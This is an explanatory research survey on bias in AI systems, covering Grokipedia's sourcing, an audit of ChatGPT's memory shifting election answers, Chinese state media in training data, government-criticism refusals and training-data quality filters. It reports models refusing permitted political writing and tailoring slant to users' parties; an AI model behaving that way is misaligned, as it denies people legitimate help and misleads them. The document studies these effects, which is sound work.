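Where Grokipedia's text stayed close to Wikipedia's, its sources hardly changed. In the rewritten articles, sources shifted to the right on average, but in many articles they shifted left, and the news outlets that Grokipedia cited most were still predominantly left-leaning. The rightward shift was strongest in articles on religion, history, and literature and art. Articles on politics, geography and business were also among those whose text differed most from Wikipedia's, but their sources were not among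 those that moved furthest right.

The list of topics is not very stable. The earlier version covered the same number of articles but listed religion, history, languages and business. Only religion and history appear in both, so the evidence for them is stronger than for the other topics.

The scores are also a rough proxy for what an article says. They come from a database built around American politics and depend on who shares an outlet's stories on social media. A football report counts as right-leaning if it appears in a paper with a conservative audience. Academic books and government documents don't count, so Grokipedia could replace a scholarly history of the Reformation with a polemical one without changing its score.

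### A difference from Wikipedia does not show which one is skewed

As with GPT-4o's history summaries, the comparison cannot show whether Grokipedia corrects a slant in Wikipedia or adds its own. Mohammadi and Yasseri cite earlier research that found Wikipedia's political articles had a modest left-leaning slant that weakened over time.

A score of zero does not mean an article is neutral either. If left-leaning newspapers did most of the good reporting on a subject, a fair article would cite them more, and forcing the average to zero would mean leaving out better sources. To decide which encyclopedia is skewed, researchers would need to compare both with an independent account of the evidence on each subject, such as a list of important facts and sources drawn up by experts from opposing sides.

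Reliability ratings have the same weakness. *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* reports that 85.3 percent of Grokipedia's articles on controversial subjects cite at least one source that Wikipedia's editors consider "generally unreliable", compared with 53 percent of Wikipedia's. If the editors' list is slanted, as Musk's supporters would argue, the comparison favours Wikipedia. But unreliability is a different problem from partisanship, and supporters of this objection would need examples of reliable outlets that the editors wrongly rejected.

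Koch and Posztos used a measure of politicians' ideology that came from neither encyclopedia. Political scientists use votes in Congress to place American politicians on a scale from roughly −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative), and Koch and Posztos had these scores for 1,022 politicians. To measure a biography's lean, they used a classifier to estimate the probability that each sentence's author supported conservatives and the probability that the author supported liberals, then subtracted the liberal probability from the conservative one.

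Both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law against most abortions in 2019. Grokipedia's sentence begins with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". That phrase raised the classifier's estimate of the probability that the author supports conservatives from almost zero to almost one, though neither version is false.

In both encyclopedias, biographies of more conservative politicians leaned further right, but the slope was about twice as steep in Grokipedia (0.437 per unit of conservatism, compared with 0.210 in Wikipedia). Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum instead of favouring a party, since its biographies of the most conservative politicians lean further right than Wikipedia's and those of the most liberal lean further left. However, their fitted equation also includes a general shift to the right. Biographies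 of politicians at the exact centre move right by 0.067, and only those of politicians more liberal than about −0.3 move left. In a larger set of biographies from February 2026, Grokipedia moved 89 percent of Republicans to the right, by 0.126 on average. It moved 53 percent of Democrats to the right, and the average shift for Democrats was 0.001.

Koch and Posztos also tested whether Grokipedia treats Musk's political allies differently. They compared 27 Republicans whose races received at least $100,000 from Musk's campaign group with 31 in similarly contested races without that money. The first group's biographies moved 0.016 further right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

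Politicians' voting records do not settle which encyclopedia is right, because they show how conservative a politician is but not how conservative a biography should sound. The classifier also cannot distinguish an author who describes a position from one who supports it. Wikipedia's articles may understate politicians' views, or Grokipedia's may adopt the tone of their supporters. Koch and Posztos think people would have to label individual sentences to tell the difference.

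Wikipedia publishes every edit and the editors' arguments about it, so readers can at least look into how an article reached its wording. Mohammadi says in Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) that AI generation "changes how and where bias enters the system" and often makes it harder to see. According to Koch and Posztos, Grokipedia has not reviewed its users' suggested edits since around April 2026.

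### The same question with ChatGPT's memory on and off

Everyone who opens a Grokipedia article sees the same text, so outsiders can compare it with other sources, but chatbot answers can depend on the user. ChatGPT's memory uses information from a person's earlier conversations to adapt later answers, even if the person never asked it to remember anything. Someone who once mentioned working at a hospital might get a different answer about a Senate race than someone who didn't.

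Researchers at Princeton University tested this just before the midterms. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit with 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants first told the researchers about their politics, which the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. Between October 31 and November 3, a browser extension sent questions through each participant's account. Some questions were about candidates' positions, the current administration or local election news. Others asked for voting advice, such as whom to choose in Texas if the cost of living matters most.

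The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received the four answers together in random order, without being told which ones had used memory.

The repeats show how much the ratings vary by chance. Suppose the two answers without memory get ratings of 0 and 0.5, and both answers with memory get 1. An answer with memory and one without then differ by 0.75 on average, while two answers from the same setting differ by 0.25 on average. Subtracting this chance variation leaves 0.5 as the effect of memory.

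| Measure | Result with memory on |
|---|---|
| Difference in slant, beyond ordinary variation | 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale |
| Movement towards the user's own party | 0.10 standard deviations |
| Outright voting recommendations | 2 of 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on |
| Sources and tone | No substantial difference |

With memory on, answers also cited government websites slightly less often and were 3 percent shorter, according to the audit quoted in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), an article for the journalism site Nieman Lab. Memory changed the slant most for questions about news.

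The average effects are small, and the figures are preliminary. The evidence that memory changes the slant (p < 0.001) is stronger than the evidence that it moves answers towards the user's party (p < 0.05). Individual answers could change much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

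The Algorithms+Elections Project summarises the first result by saying that personalised answers contain "more partisan slant", but the measure shows only that their slant is different. In the project's other example, a Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. The answer moved towards the user's party and also became more balanced.

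The voting-advice questions already stated what the person cared about most, so ChatGPT did not need memory to find that out, although some personalisation is useful and a nurse arguably should hear more about hospitals. Since the sources and tone hardly changed, the researchers think the slant came from what the answers emphasised. An audit like NewsGuard's, which counts the sites in an answer, would not detect this.

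### What standard audits miss

Most audits send questions to a model through an API, which lets a program query the model directly. This makes it easy to ask thousands of questions, but the model lacks the company's usual system prompt, some of the chatbot's tools and any stored information about the user. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites the LLM Election Observatory as an example of an audit that does not reflect how people use chatbots. Abazorius (2026), in *Q&A*, describes it as a dashboard from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that tracked in real time how popular chatbots answered questions about the midterms. Such a dashboard can show how a model's default answers change during a campaign, but not what a particular voter reads.

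Using real accounts does not solve the problem if researchers then average over all users. If memory moved every Democrat's answers 0.1 points towards the Democrats and every Republican's answers 0.1 points towards the Republicans, the average slant would not change as long as there were equal numbers of each. An auditor who looked only at that average would wrongly report that memory had no political effect.

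The Princeton design also has gaps. Turning memory off does not make a user anonymous, because the model often still receives the person's full name, approximate location and information about how they use ChatGPT. If these details also affect the slant, the comparison misses their effect. The participants were willing to install an extension that recorded their answers, so they may not be typical. The audit covered only one chatbot, and it measured answers, not users' opinions. A shift towards the user's own party would be more likely to strengthen a view than to change it, and users may overlook it, as many did when slanted autocomplete suggestions matched their views.

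## Government-controlled media in training data

Major American chatbots tend to describe China's government more favourably when asked about it in Chinese than when asked the same question in English. The gap appears even without a web search, so it probably comes from the model itself.

Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, May 2026), attribute the gap to pretraining. They argue that when a government controls its country's media, it also changes the text that AI companies later collect from the web. Companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders cannot check this directly. The researchers instead ran six studies, five on China and one on 37 other countries, and argue that media control best explains the results as a whole.

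### Scripted news on ordinary websites

China's government censors the press and also writes some of the news. The Communist Party's Publicity Department and other central bodies send scripts to newspapers, which print them alongside their own reporting. In earlier work, members of a research team traced 530,694 newspaper articles to such scripts. The team then added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, and called the combined set "state-coordinated media".

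They then searched for this text in CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models, which contains about 190 million documents in Chinese. Their program listed every five-word sequence in a document and compared the lists:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Here *a<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are the numbers of times that sequence *i* appears in each document. If two documents each contain 100 different sequences and share 20 of them, the similarity is 20 / (10 × 10) = 0.2, which was the threshold for a match. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs just above this threshold. One judged that 86 percent of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95 percent did.

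About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, matched. The rate was similar for documents that mentioned football or the weather. For documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, it ranged from 3.28 to 23.98 percent, depending on the term.

Only 12.2 percent of the matching documents came from a known Chinese government or news site. This is probably an underestimate because the list of sites was incomplete, but the text has clearly spread far beyond official pages. The ten sites with the most matches include a biotech company's site, a machine manufacturer's site and a site for reading fiction. Most matching pages contain only excerpts of official text, often mixed with unrelated material. A developer who blocked every known government and news site would therefore still collect most of the matching documents.

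The researchers also report that matches outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by about 41 to 1. That ratio exaggerates the difference, because they counted official text on any website but Wikipedia text only on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, they found it in 0.13 percent of documents, which makes the ratio about 12 to 1.

Matching may count a page that quotes an official speech only to criticise it. It also finds only text that exists, so it cannot measure how much criticism censors removed or writers were afraid to publish. This missing criticism could skew a model as much as the scripts do.

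### What commercial models have memorised

CulturaX shows what a typical public collection contains, but OpenAI and Anthropic may have used different data or removed official text, so the researchers looked for traces of official text in the models themselves. Models memorise a small part of their training text, mostly passages that appear many times, and can reproduce a memorised passage when given its beginning.

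The test used 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, many of them party slogans, and about as many phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. Each model received the first ten words of a phrase and had to continue it. The researchers counted the single-character changes needed to turn the model's ending into the real one, then divided by the length of the longer of the two. A phrase counted as memorised if the result was below 0.4, so five changes in a 20-character ending, which give 0.25, would qualify.

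Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the official phrases. These rates were at least as high as those for the ordinary web phrases.

A sceptic could object that official phrases are so formulaic that a model could guess the ending without having seen it. To test this, the researchers searched 9.5 million documents for every ending that followed each ten-word opening, and calculated the entropy:

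$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of cases with ending *i*. Entropy is zero if the opening always has the same ending and rises as more endings become common. Median entropy was 0.836 for official phrases and 0.002 for ordinary ones, so the endings of official phrases were harder to guess. Many ordinary phrases were boilerplate, such as the disclaimer that a website does not endorse the articles it republishes.

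In a harder test, the researchers randomly selected three-sentence passages from 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. Models reproduced the second half of a passage in only 50 cases. Some of these are weak evidence, such as a report on a rocket launch whose ending repeats a photo caption already in the prompt. Others are more convincing. Given the start of a 2015 report on an interest rate cut, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus all continued in nearly the same words and gave the correct new rates, 5.1 percent for loans and 2.25 percent for deposits, neither of which was in the prompt.

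So commercial models had almost certainly been trained on some of this text, although perhaps from a site that had copied it. The tests cannot show how much of it they were trained on or whether it changed their answers about politics.

### Training one model on three kinds of Chinese text

To test whether such text can change a model's answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with very little Chinese in its original data. They made three versions, each with a different kind of Chinese text, and then used the same set of mostly English instructions to train all three to answer questions. The table shows how each version answered "Is China an autocracy?" in Chinese.

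| Added text | How the researchers chose it | Answer after 64,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| Scripted news | Newspaper articles traced to government scripts | No, China is a democracy that reflects "people's democracy" |
| Other state-controlled news | Unscripted articles with similar topics, years and lengths | No, China is a socialist state with a "hybrid" system |
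| General web text | CulturaX pages of similar length, without state-coordinated text | Yes, China is an autocratic state led by the Communist Party |

They also asked 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from the original model, which had received the same instruction training but no extra Chinese text, and chose the one more favourable to China. If the added text had no effect, GPT-4o would choose each model's answers about half the time. With only 6,400 examples of scripted news added, it chose the retrained model's answer in almost 80 percent of comparisons.

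The version trained on scripted news became more favourable to China than the versions trained on general Chinese web text or other state-controlled news, which suggests that the scripts' content or wording has an effect of its own. The comparison with web text tests whether any Chinese text would have the same effect, perhaps because Chinese writers tend to see their country more positively than foreigners do. The web-text version did become more favourable, but by less. The comparison with other state-controlled news tests whether news reports might affect the model differently from other web pages, or whether the scripts might cover more flattering topics, because those articles covered broadly similar topics in the same years.

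The comparison probably understates the state's total influence. Journalists at state-controlled newspapers work under censorship even when nobody sends them a script, and so do many people who write on the Chinese web. None of the three collections shows what Chinese text would look like without media control.

A win rate of 80 percent also does not measure how much more favourable the answers were, since a slightly warmer answer counts as much as a reversed verdict. Single examples can mislead as well. Asked whether China's local elections were fair, the version trained on general web text answered that they were and added that China had a multi-party system. The version trained on other state-controlled news mentioned problems, including the need for government approval of candidates.

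The experiment differs from commercial training in an important way, because Llama 2 was trained on the Chinese text after everything else, and models tend to be influenced more by the text they are trained on last. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be mixed with far more text from other sources. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 gave similar results but doesn't remove this difference.

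### The same question in Chinese and English

The extra training changed answers in Chinese the most. It also changed answers in Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, two languages that share some tokens (the small units of text that models process) with Chinese. Answers in English changed less. If commercial models learned from Chinese official text in the same way, their answers should also be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

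The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants chose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which language the question had been asked in. They chose the answer to the Chinese question 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China, but only 52.8 percent of the time for questions about other countries, which is close to chance. This suggests that GPT-3.5 is not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

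However, the 52.8 percent averages quite different results. On some questions about other countries, most assistants preferred the answer to the Chinese question, and on others, the answer to the English one. A larger test with model judges helps explain this variation. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but showed no clear preference for the United States or Britain.

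For questions about China, the model judges chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese 68.8 percent of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 88.2 percent for the larger Claude 3 Opus, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84 percent for GPT-4o. Correcting the judges' choices with a sample of human ratings hardly changed the results.

As with Grokipedia and Wikipedia, the gap between the two answers does not show which one is skewed. The researchers treat English as a reasonable comparison because it dominates the training data, but English-language writers have their own slant on China.

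### What real users ask

The researchers wrote these questions themselves, and many were blunt, such as whether a particular leader was a dictator. To see whether the gap also appears in ordinary use, they took questions that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Again, all the models they tested gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

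In a sample of Chinese-language political requests from WildChat, half asked ChatGPT to write something, often for school or work, and only 30 percent asked for information or an opinion. A slant in a school essay may be harder to notice because the student didn't ask for a judgment of the government. It may also reach people who never used the chatbot, for example through social media posts that ChatGPT rewrote.

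### Press freedom in 37 countries

If media control causes the gap, it should also appear in other countries with little press freedom. The researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of their national language, such as Turkmenistan, Vietnam, Poland and Norway. Spanish would be unsuitable because Spanish text comes from many countries with different media.

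Researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in the national language and in English. The less free a country's press was, the more the answers in its own language favoured those in power. Where the press was freest, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English, or somewhat less so.

The researchers tested two other explanations. Some languages might produce more positive answers on every subject, so they also asked in each language about the United States and China. The link with press freedom did not appear for these questions. English might also be an unusual baseline, so they repeated the test with Spanish and Chinese as baselines instead. The pattern held, except for Claude 3 Sonnet when Chinese was the baseline.

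This is still a correlation. Countries with little press freedom differ from freer ones in other ways, including how much text exists in their languages, and a model may be less reliable in a language that is rare in its training data.

### Do Chinese speakers simply like their government more?

Ordinary differences between language communities are the most serious rival explanation. People often write more warmly about their own country than foreigners do, and a model trained on their text would learn this even if no government interfered. The Llama experiment suggests this is part of the answer, since even general Chinese web text made the model more favourable. But it cannot explain why scripted news had a larger effect. Patriotism alone should also produce a gap for countries such as Norway, and the 37-country study found none in the countries with the freest press.

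The model might also infer a user's nationality from the language and give the answer that person seems likely to want. The results for the freest countries are evidence against this too, unless the model has learned that people there prefer criticism of their governments. That possibility is hard to separate from media control, because what people say publicly about their government depends partly on what they are allowed to read and write.

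The researchers have less evidence against a third explanation, that companies' post-training works differently in different languages. They can rule it out for the Llama experiment, where all versions received the same instructions. They also found that the effect of scripted news shrank when they translated those instructions into Chinese, so post-training can weaken a slant a model learned earlier. Nobody outside the companies knows how much post-training GPT or Claude received in Chinese, or what it rewarded.

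The link between official text and commercial models' answers remains an inference. The Llama experiment shows that training on scripted news can cause a slant, and the memorisation tests show that commercial models were trained on some of it, but no outsider can remove that text from GPT-4o's training data and retrain the model. A company could run this experiment on a smaller model with its own data, which would measure the size of the effect much more directly.

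### The test on newer models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it was published, companies had essentially retired the models it covered. The researchers therefore repeated the main tests on newer models and published the results on a companion website. *Model Audit* reports that all nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the link with press freedom also persists.

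The method compares answers in two languages, so a model with the same slant in both would show no gap. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro had one of the smaller gaps. The judges chose its answer to the Chinese question in only 59 percent of comparisons about China, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. In English, for example, it described the country's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy".

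The researchers therefore also compared the models with each other, as they explain in *Cross-Model Audit*. They used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength *s* based on its wins and losses:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 40 times as high as the average model for favourability to China. A judge comparing its answer with an average model's would be expected to choose DeepSeek's as more favourable about 98 percent of the time.

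The new tests left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. A refusal usually loses to a real answer, so including refusals could make a cautious model look biased. But this exclusion may remove the most sensitive questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8 percent of the prompts.

According to *Memorization Evidence*, newer and larger models also memorised more of the official phrases. Changes in the test may explain some of this increase. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment and let them write up to four times as much. They searched the whole response for the expected ending, so a longer response had more chances to match. These changes matter less for comparisons between official and ordinary phrases within the same model, and newer models still complete the official ones more often.

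### Refusals to criticise governments

Media control may also affect which requests a model refuses. The Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models for its report *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It asked them for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries with strict limits on speech, such as China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14 percent of requests about freer countries. The requests came from Australia, where such criticism is legal.

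Refusal rates varied widely between models. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in the Fortune article *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* that Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump.

These refusals are a different skew from the one in the Nature paper. When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting governments that allow free speech. They also advised against protests more often in restrictive countries, but usually because protesting there is dangerous. A model could learn this caution from web pages about people jailed for criticising a king, or from a company's safety training. The Oversight Board says it cannot determine the cause. The models' own explanations don't help, because some cited a general rule against criticising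 named leaders and then criticised other leaders.

### How scripted text loses its source

Suppose the Publicity Department sends out an article praising a party congress, and 30 newspapers print it. A machine manufacturer copies two paragraphs to fill its website's news page. Common Crawl, an organisation that collects billions of public web pages, saves all these pages. The makers of a training dataset remove duplicates, but the manufacturer's page also contains advertisements and product news, so it doesn't look like a duplicate.

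The same phrases appear on many apparently unrelated sites in this collection, so a model trained on it becomes more likely to continue a sentence about the congress with them. When a user asks about the congress, the model may produce a similar phrase in its usual even tone, without mentioning the Publicity Department. The user may take the answer for a summary of many independent sources, although much of it came from one office. Waight and colleagues call this "laundering". A voter who sees a link to a partisan site can at least look into who runs it, but an answer from a model's training comes with no link.

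Official text can influence a model without anyone intending it to. The government wants to persuade its own citizens, the manufacturer wants something to put on its website, and the AI company wants more Chinese text. Official text is also easier to obtain, because governments pay for it and give it away. Many independent newspapers depend on subscriptions and put their articles behind paywalls, and some, such as the New York Times, have sued to stop AI companies from using their work without payment.

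The researchers expect the influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot of text, repeats the same wording, and uses a language that is spoken mainly in one country and has little other text in the training data. This influence is not unique to authoritarian governments. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, the researchers found signs that public health agencies can influence models in the same way. Repetition can spread useful advice as well as propaganda, so removing all official text would also remove some useful advice.

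A company could hide the gap between languages by translating every question into English before the model answers it. Users would then get similar answers in both languages, but any slant the model had learned would remain, and an audit that compares languages could no longer detect it. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models in the past. It predicts that they will try, if they are not doing so already, because more and more people rely on the answers.

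## Text filters and archive labels used to prepare training data

Chinese official text reaches language models partly because there is so much of it on the web. But developers throw away most of the web text they collect, so a model's training data also depends on how they decide what to keep. Much of the web is spam, privacy policies, stray computer code, pornography or hate speech. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports that DCLM-Baseline, an open training collection, keeps only 1 or 2 percent of its raw text. Nobody could read all the raw text, so developers use quality filters to select from it.

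### How a quality filter works

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe a widely used kind. Developers pick a small set of texts they assume to be good, such as Wikipedia articles, and a sample of ordinary web pages. A classifier learns to tell the two apart. It then scores every page in the collection from 0 to 1, and the developers keep only the pages above some threshold. For a perfect classifier, the score of a text *x* would be:

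$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

Here *p*<sub>good</sub> is the probability of finding such a text among the good examples, and *p*<sub>web</sub> is the probability of finding it among ordinary web pages. A text four times as likely among the good examples as among ordinary web pages scores 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

A page scores highly under this formula if it resembles the chosen examples and differs from the rest of the web. The formula doesn't measure whether the page is true, useful or well argued. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that this kind of "quality" is close to similarity of style or subject.

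A filter can change how much of the data a group contributes without any information about who wrote what. Suppose group A wrote 900 of 1,000 pages and group B wrote 100. If 20 percent of A's pages pass the filter and 10 percent of B's do, the final collection has 180 pages by A and 10 by B. Group B's share has fallen from 10 percent to 5.3 percent. In general, if *b* is B's original share and *r* is each group's pass rate:

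$$\text{B's new share} = \frac{b\,r_B}{b\,r_B + (1-b)\,r_A}$$

Developers usually run several filters in a row, such as language, abuse and quality filters, and their effects multiply. If two more filters each pass B's remaining pages at half the rate of A's, B's share drops to 1.4 percent.

### GPT-3's filter and school newspapers

*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) was the first close test of whose writing a filter favours. The researchers rebuilt the filter for OpenAI's GPT-3 from its published description. The filter's examples of good text came from Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Contributors to these sources are not representative of the public. Wikipedia's editors are mostly men and seldom live in rural areas, and 1 percent of the websites in the Reddit collection supplied 75 percent of its documents.

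The researchers scored 910,000 newspaper articles from 1,410 American high schools. The articles are useful because they are all the same kind of writing, and census data describe the area around each school. Articles from larger schools and from schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher on average.

The average score was 1 percentage point higher for each doubling of home values, each 17-point increase in the share of adults with a degree, or each 14-point increase in the urban share of the population. These modest differences add up. By these estimates, a school in an entirely urban county where 60 percent of adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher than one in an entirely rural county where 20 percent do, if homes in the urban county also cost four times as much.

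All the factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation in scores between schools. Subject matter may account for part of the link, because the main comparison of schools did not adjust for what the students wrote about. In a separate analysis of opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. So a rural newspaper with more short, personal pieces would score lower even if its students wrote just as well. The study also measured scores, so it does not show how many articles GPT-3's developers would have removed. The developers made high-scoring pages more likely to be included but did not use a fixed threshold.

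Gururangan and colleagues then compared the filter with three other standards of quality. Articles from factually unreliable news outlets scored about as high as articles from reliable ones. In essays from an English test for foreign students, the filter's scores were only weakly correlated with the examiners' marks (0.12). They depended far more on the essay question. Answers about whether advertisements exaggerate scored much higher than answers about travelling in a group, which tended to include personal experiences. Among books, the filter scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays lower than fan fiction.

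The researchers acknowledge that these standards are also biased, since white men have won most Pulitzer Prizes. But a filter that cannot distinguish reliable news from unreliable news measures quality poorly by almost any definition.

### Whose websites the filters remove

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where the owners describe who they are, what they do and where they live. It paired each description with another page from the same site and ran ten filters on that page, six for quality and four for detecting English.

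The filter comparison used two simulated developers, a strict one who keeps only the top-scoring tenth of pages and a lenient one who removes only the lowest-scoring tenth. If a filter treated all occupations alike, every figure in the table would be about 10 percent.

| Good examples the filter learned from | Most often kept by the strict developer | Most often removed by the lenient developer |
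|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit (GPT-3's mix) | News correspondents, 38% | Home inspectors, 33% |
| Pages linked on Reddit | Game developers, 43% | Home inspectors, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News correspondents, 32% | Quilters, 25% |
| Wikipedia | Laureates, 35% | Wedding planners, 21% |

The filters mostly select by subject, and people in different occupations write about different subjects. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations tended to score slightly lower. If home inspectors' pages are removed and a model's training text about houses comes mainly from news reports, that text may contain less information about damp and wiring, even though the inspectors' pages are often advertisements that many readers would not mind losing.

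Some results don't fit the idea that filters favour the powerful. Lucy and colleagues found that nearly all the filters favoured pages by individuals over pages by organisations. They had expected the opposite, because organisations can pay editors. They also found no significant link between a country's wealth and its pages' scores.

One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from East Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the removed East Asian pages included a Chinese translation, and others had foreign names that the filter misidentified as another language. Asian pages still scored lowest on all four language filters after the researchers adjusted for subject and length.

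### African American Language in open collections

African American Language is a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, which many but not all Black Americans use. For example, "he be driving" means that he habitually drives. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) searched for it in 12 open training collections, using a classifier that estimates which variety of English a text is written in. The table shows some of the results.

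| Collection | Documents labelled as African American Language |
|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (lightly filtered) | 0.18% |
| C4 without its list of banned words | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu (selected for educational value) | 0.0009% |

Deas and colleagues call this underrepresentation compared with the US population. That baseline is rough, because the collections contain English from all over the world and many Black Americans write online in mainstream English. Comparing versions of the same collection avoids this problem. The paper's totals imply that C4's list of banned words removed about 8 percent of all documents but 37 percent of those labelled as African American Language.

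Three native speakers of African American Language with training in linguistics then read 1,054 of the texts from C4. They often disagreed with the classifier, especially on texts to which it gave the highest probabilities. They found features of the language in 45 percent of texts with a probability of 50 to 60 percent, but in only 23 percent of texts above 90 percent. Many of the texts above 90 percent that lacked these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names.

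Even the texts that contained features of African American Language were often not authentic. In the filtered version of C4, the readers thought a native speaker was unlikely to have written 51 percent of them. Most of these did not seem to be written by a person, and others came from companies imitating the style on social media. At least 12 percent of the documents labelled as African American Language in this version overlapped with hip hop lyrics, which are a real part of Black culture but a poor guide to how people talk to a doctor or a chatbot.

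The readers also judged that 24.5 percent of the texts reinforced stereotypes and that 28.9 percent would be inappropriate for a model to write. These figures are much less certain, because the readers agreed little on which texts were inappropriate and no more than expected by chance on which reinforced stereotypes. But they judged such texts to be more common without the list of banned words, so the list removed some harmful caricatures along with ordinary writing.

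In a test of 16 filters on 235,490 texts labelled as African American Language and an equal number labelled as White Mainstream English, 13 filters gave the African American Language texts lower scores on average. Developers would therefore be more likely to remove those texts.

This result is weaker than it looks. The researchers used only texts that the classifier rated at least 80 percent likely to be African American Language, and in C4 the readers had found African American Language in fewer than a third of such texts. If this sample also contained many lists of search terms, low scores for those lists may have been justified. The African American texts were also about a third shorter on average, and some filters give higher scores to long texts.

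Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, although *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* warns that filtering with Wikipedia-trained models removes minority dialects. That warning is about filters that measure how poorly a small language model predicts a text. Lucy and colleagues found that such a filter ranked subjects quite differently from a classifier also trained on Wikipedia, so the results depend on the type of filter as well as the examples.

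In another test, 11 of the 16 filters gave transcripts of real conversations between speakers of African American Language higher scores than tweets or lyrics. Such transcripts are rare on the web, so Deas and colleagues think the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that models answer questions less accurately in this variety of English, and scarce training text could help explain why.

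### Newer filters

Some newer filters learn from different examples but still select by subject and style. FineWeb-Edu's filter learned from pages that a language model had rated for educational value, and DCLM's learned partly from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that FineWeb-Edu leans towards science and academic writing, which suits the exam-style tests that developers use to compare models. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) finds that DCLM's filter probably keeps too little computer code.

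The choice of examples can also be partly a matter of chance. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that the sample of good texts heavily influenced which fields of knowledge the filter selected, and that changing the sample affected the finished model more than the randomness of training did. *propella-1* (2026), which compared six European languages, reports that a threshold that works in one language may be too strict in another.

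These studies did not measure whose writing the filters remove, so it is unclear whether the links with wealth and education persist. The closest recent evidence comes from *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), which tested four filters for harmful content on sentences from the web. A list of banned sexual words flagged 61.4 percent of sentences that mentioned women and 47.3 percent of those that mentioned men. The figures were 76.8 percent for transgender people and 48.5 percent for people described as cisgender (not transgender).

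These percentages cover only sentences that had already set off at least one of the four filters, so they are not overall removal rates. The direction of the difference also depends on the list. A list of slurs flagged mentions of transgender people less often than mentions of cisgender people. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5 percent of the flagged sentences they read, but the researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

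### A label from the New York Times archive

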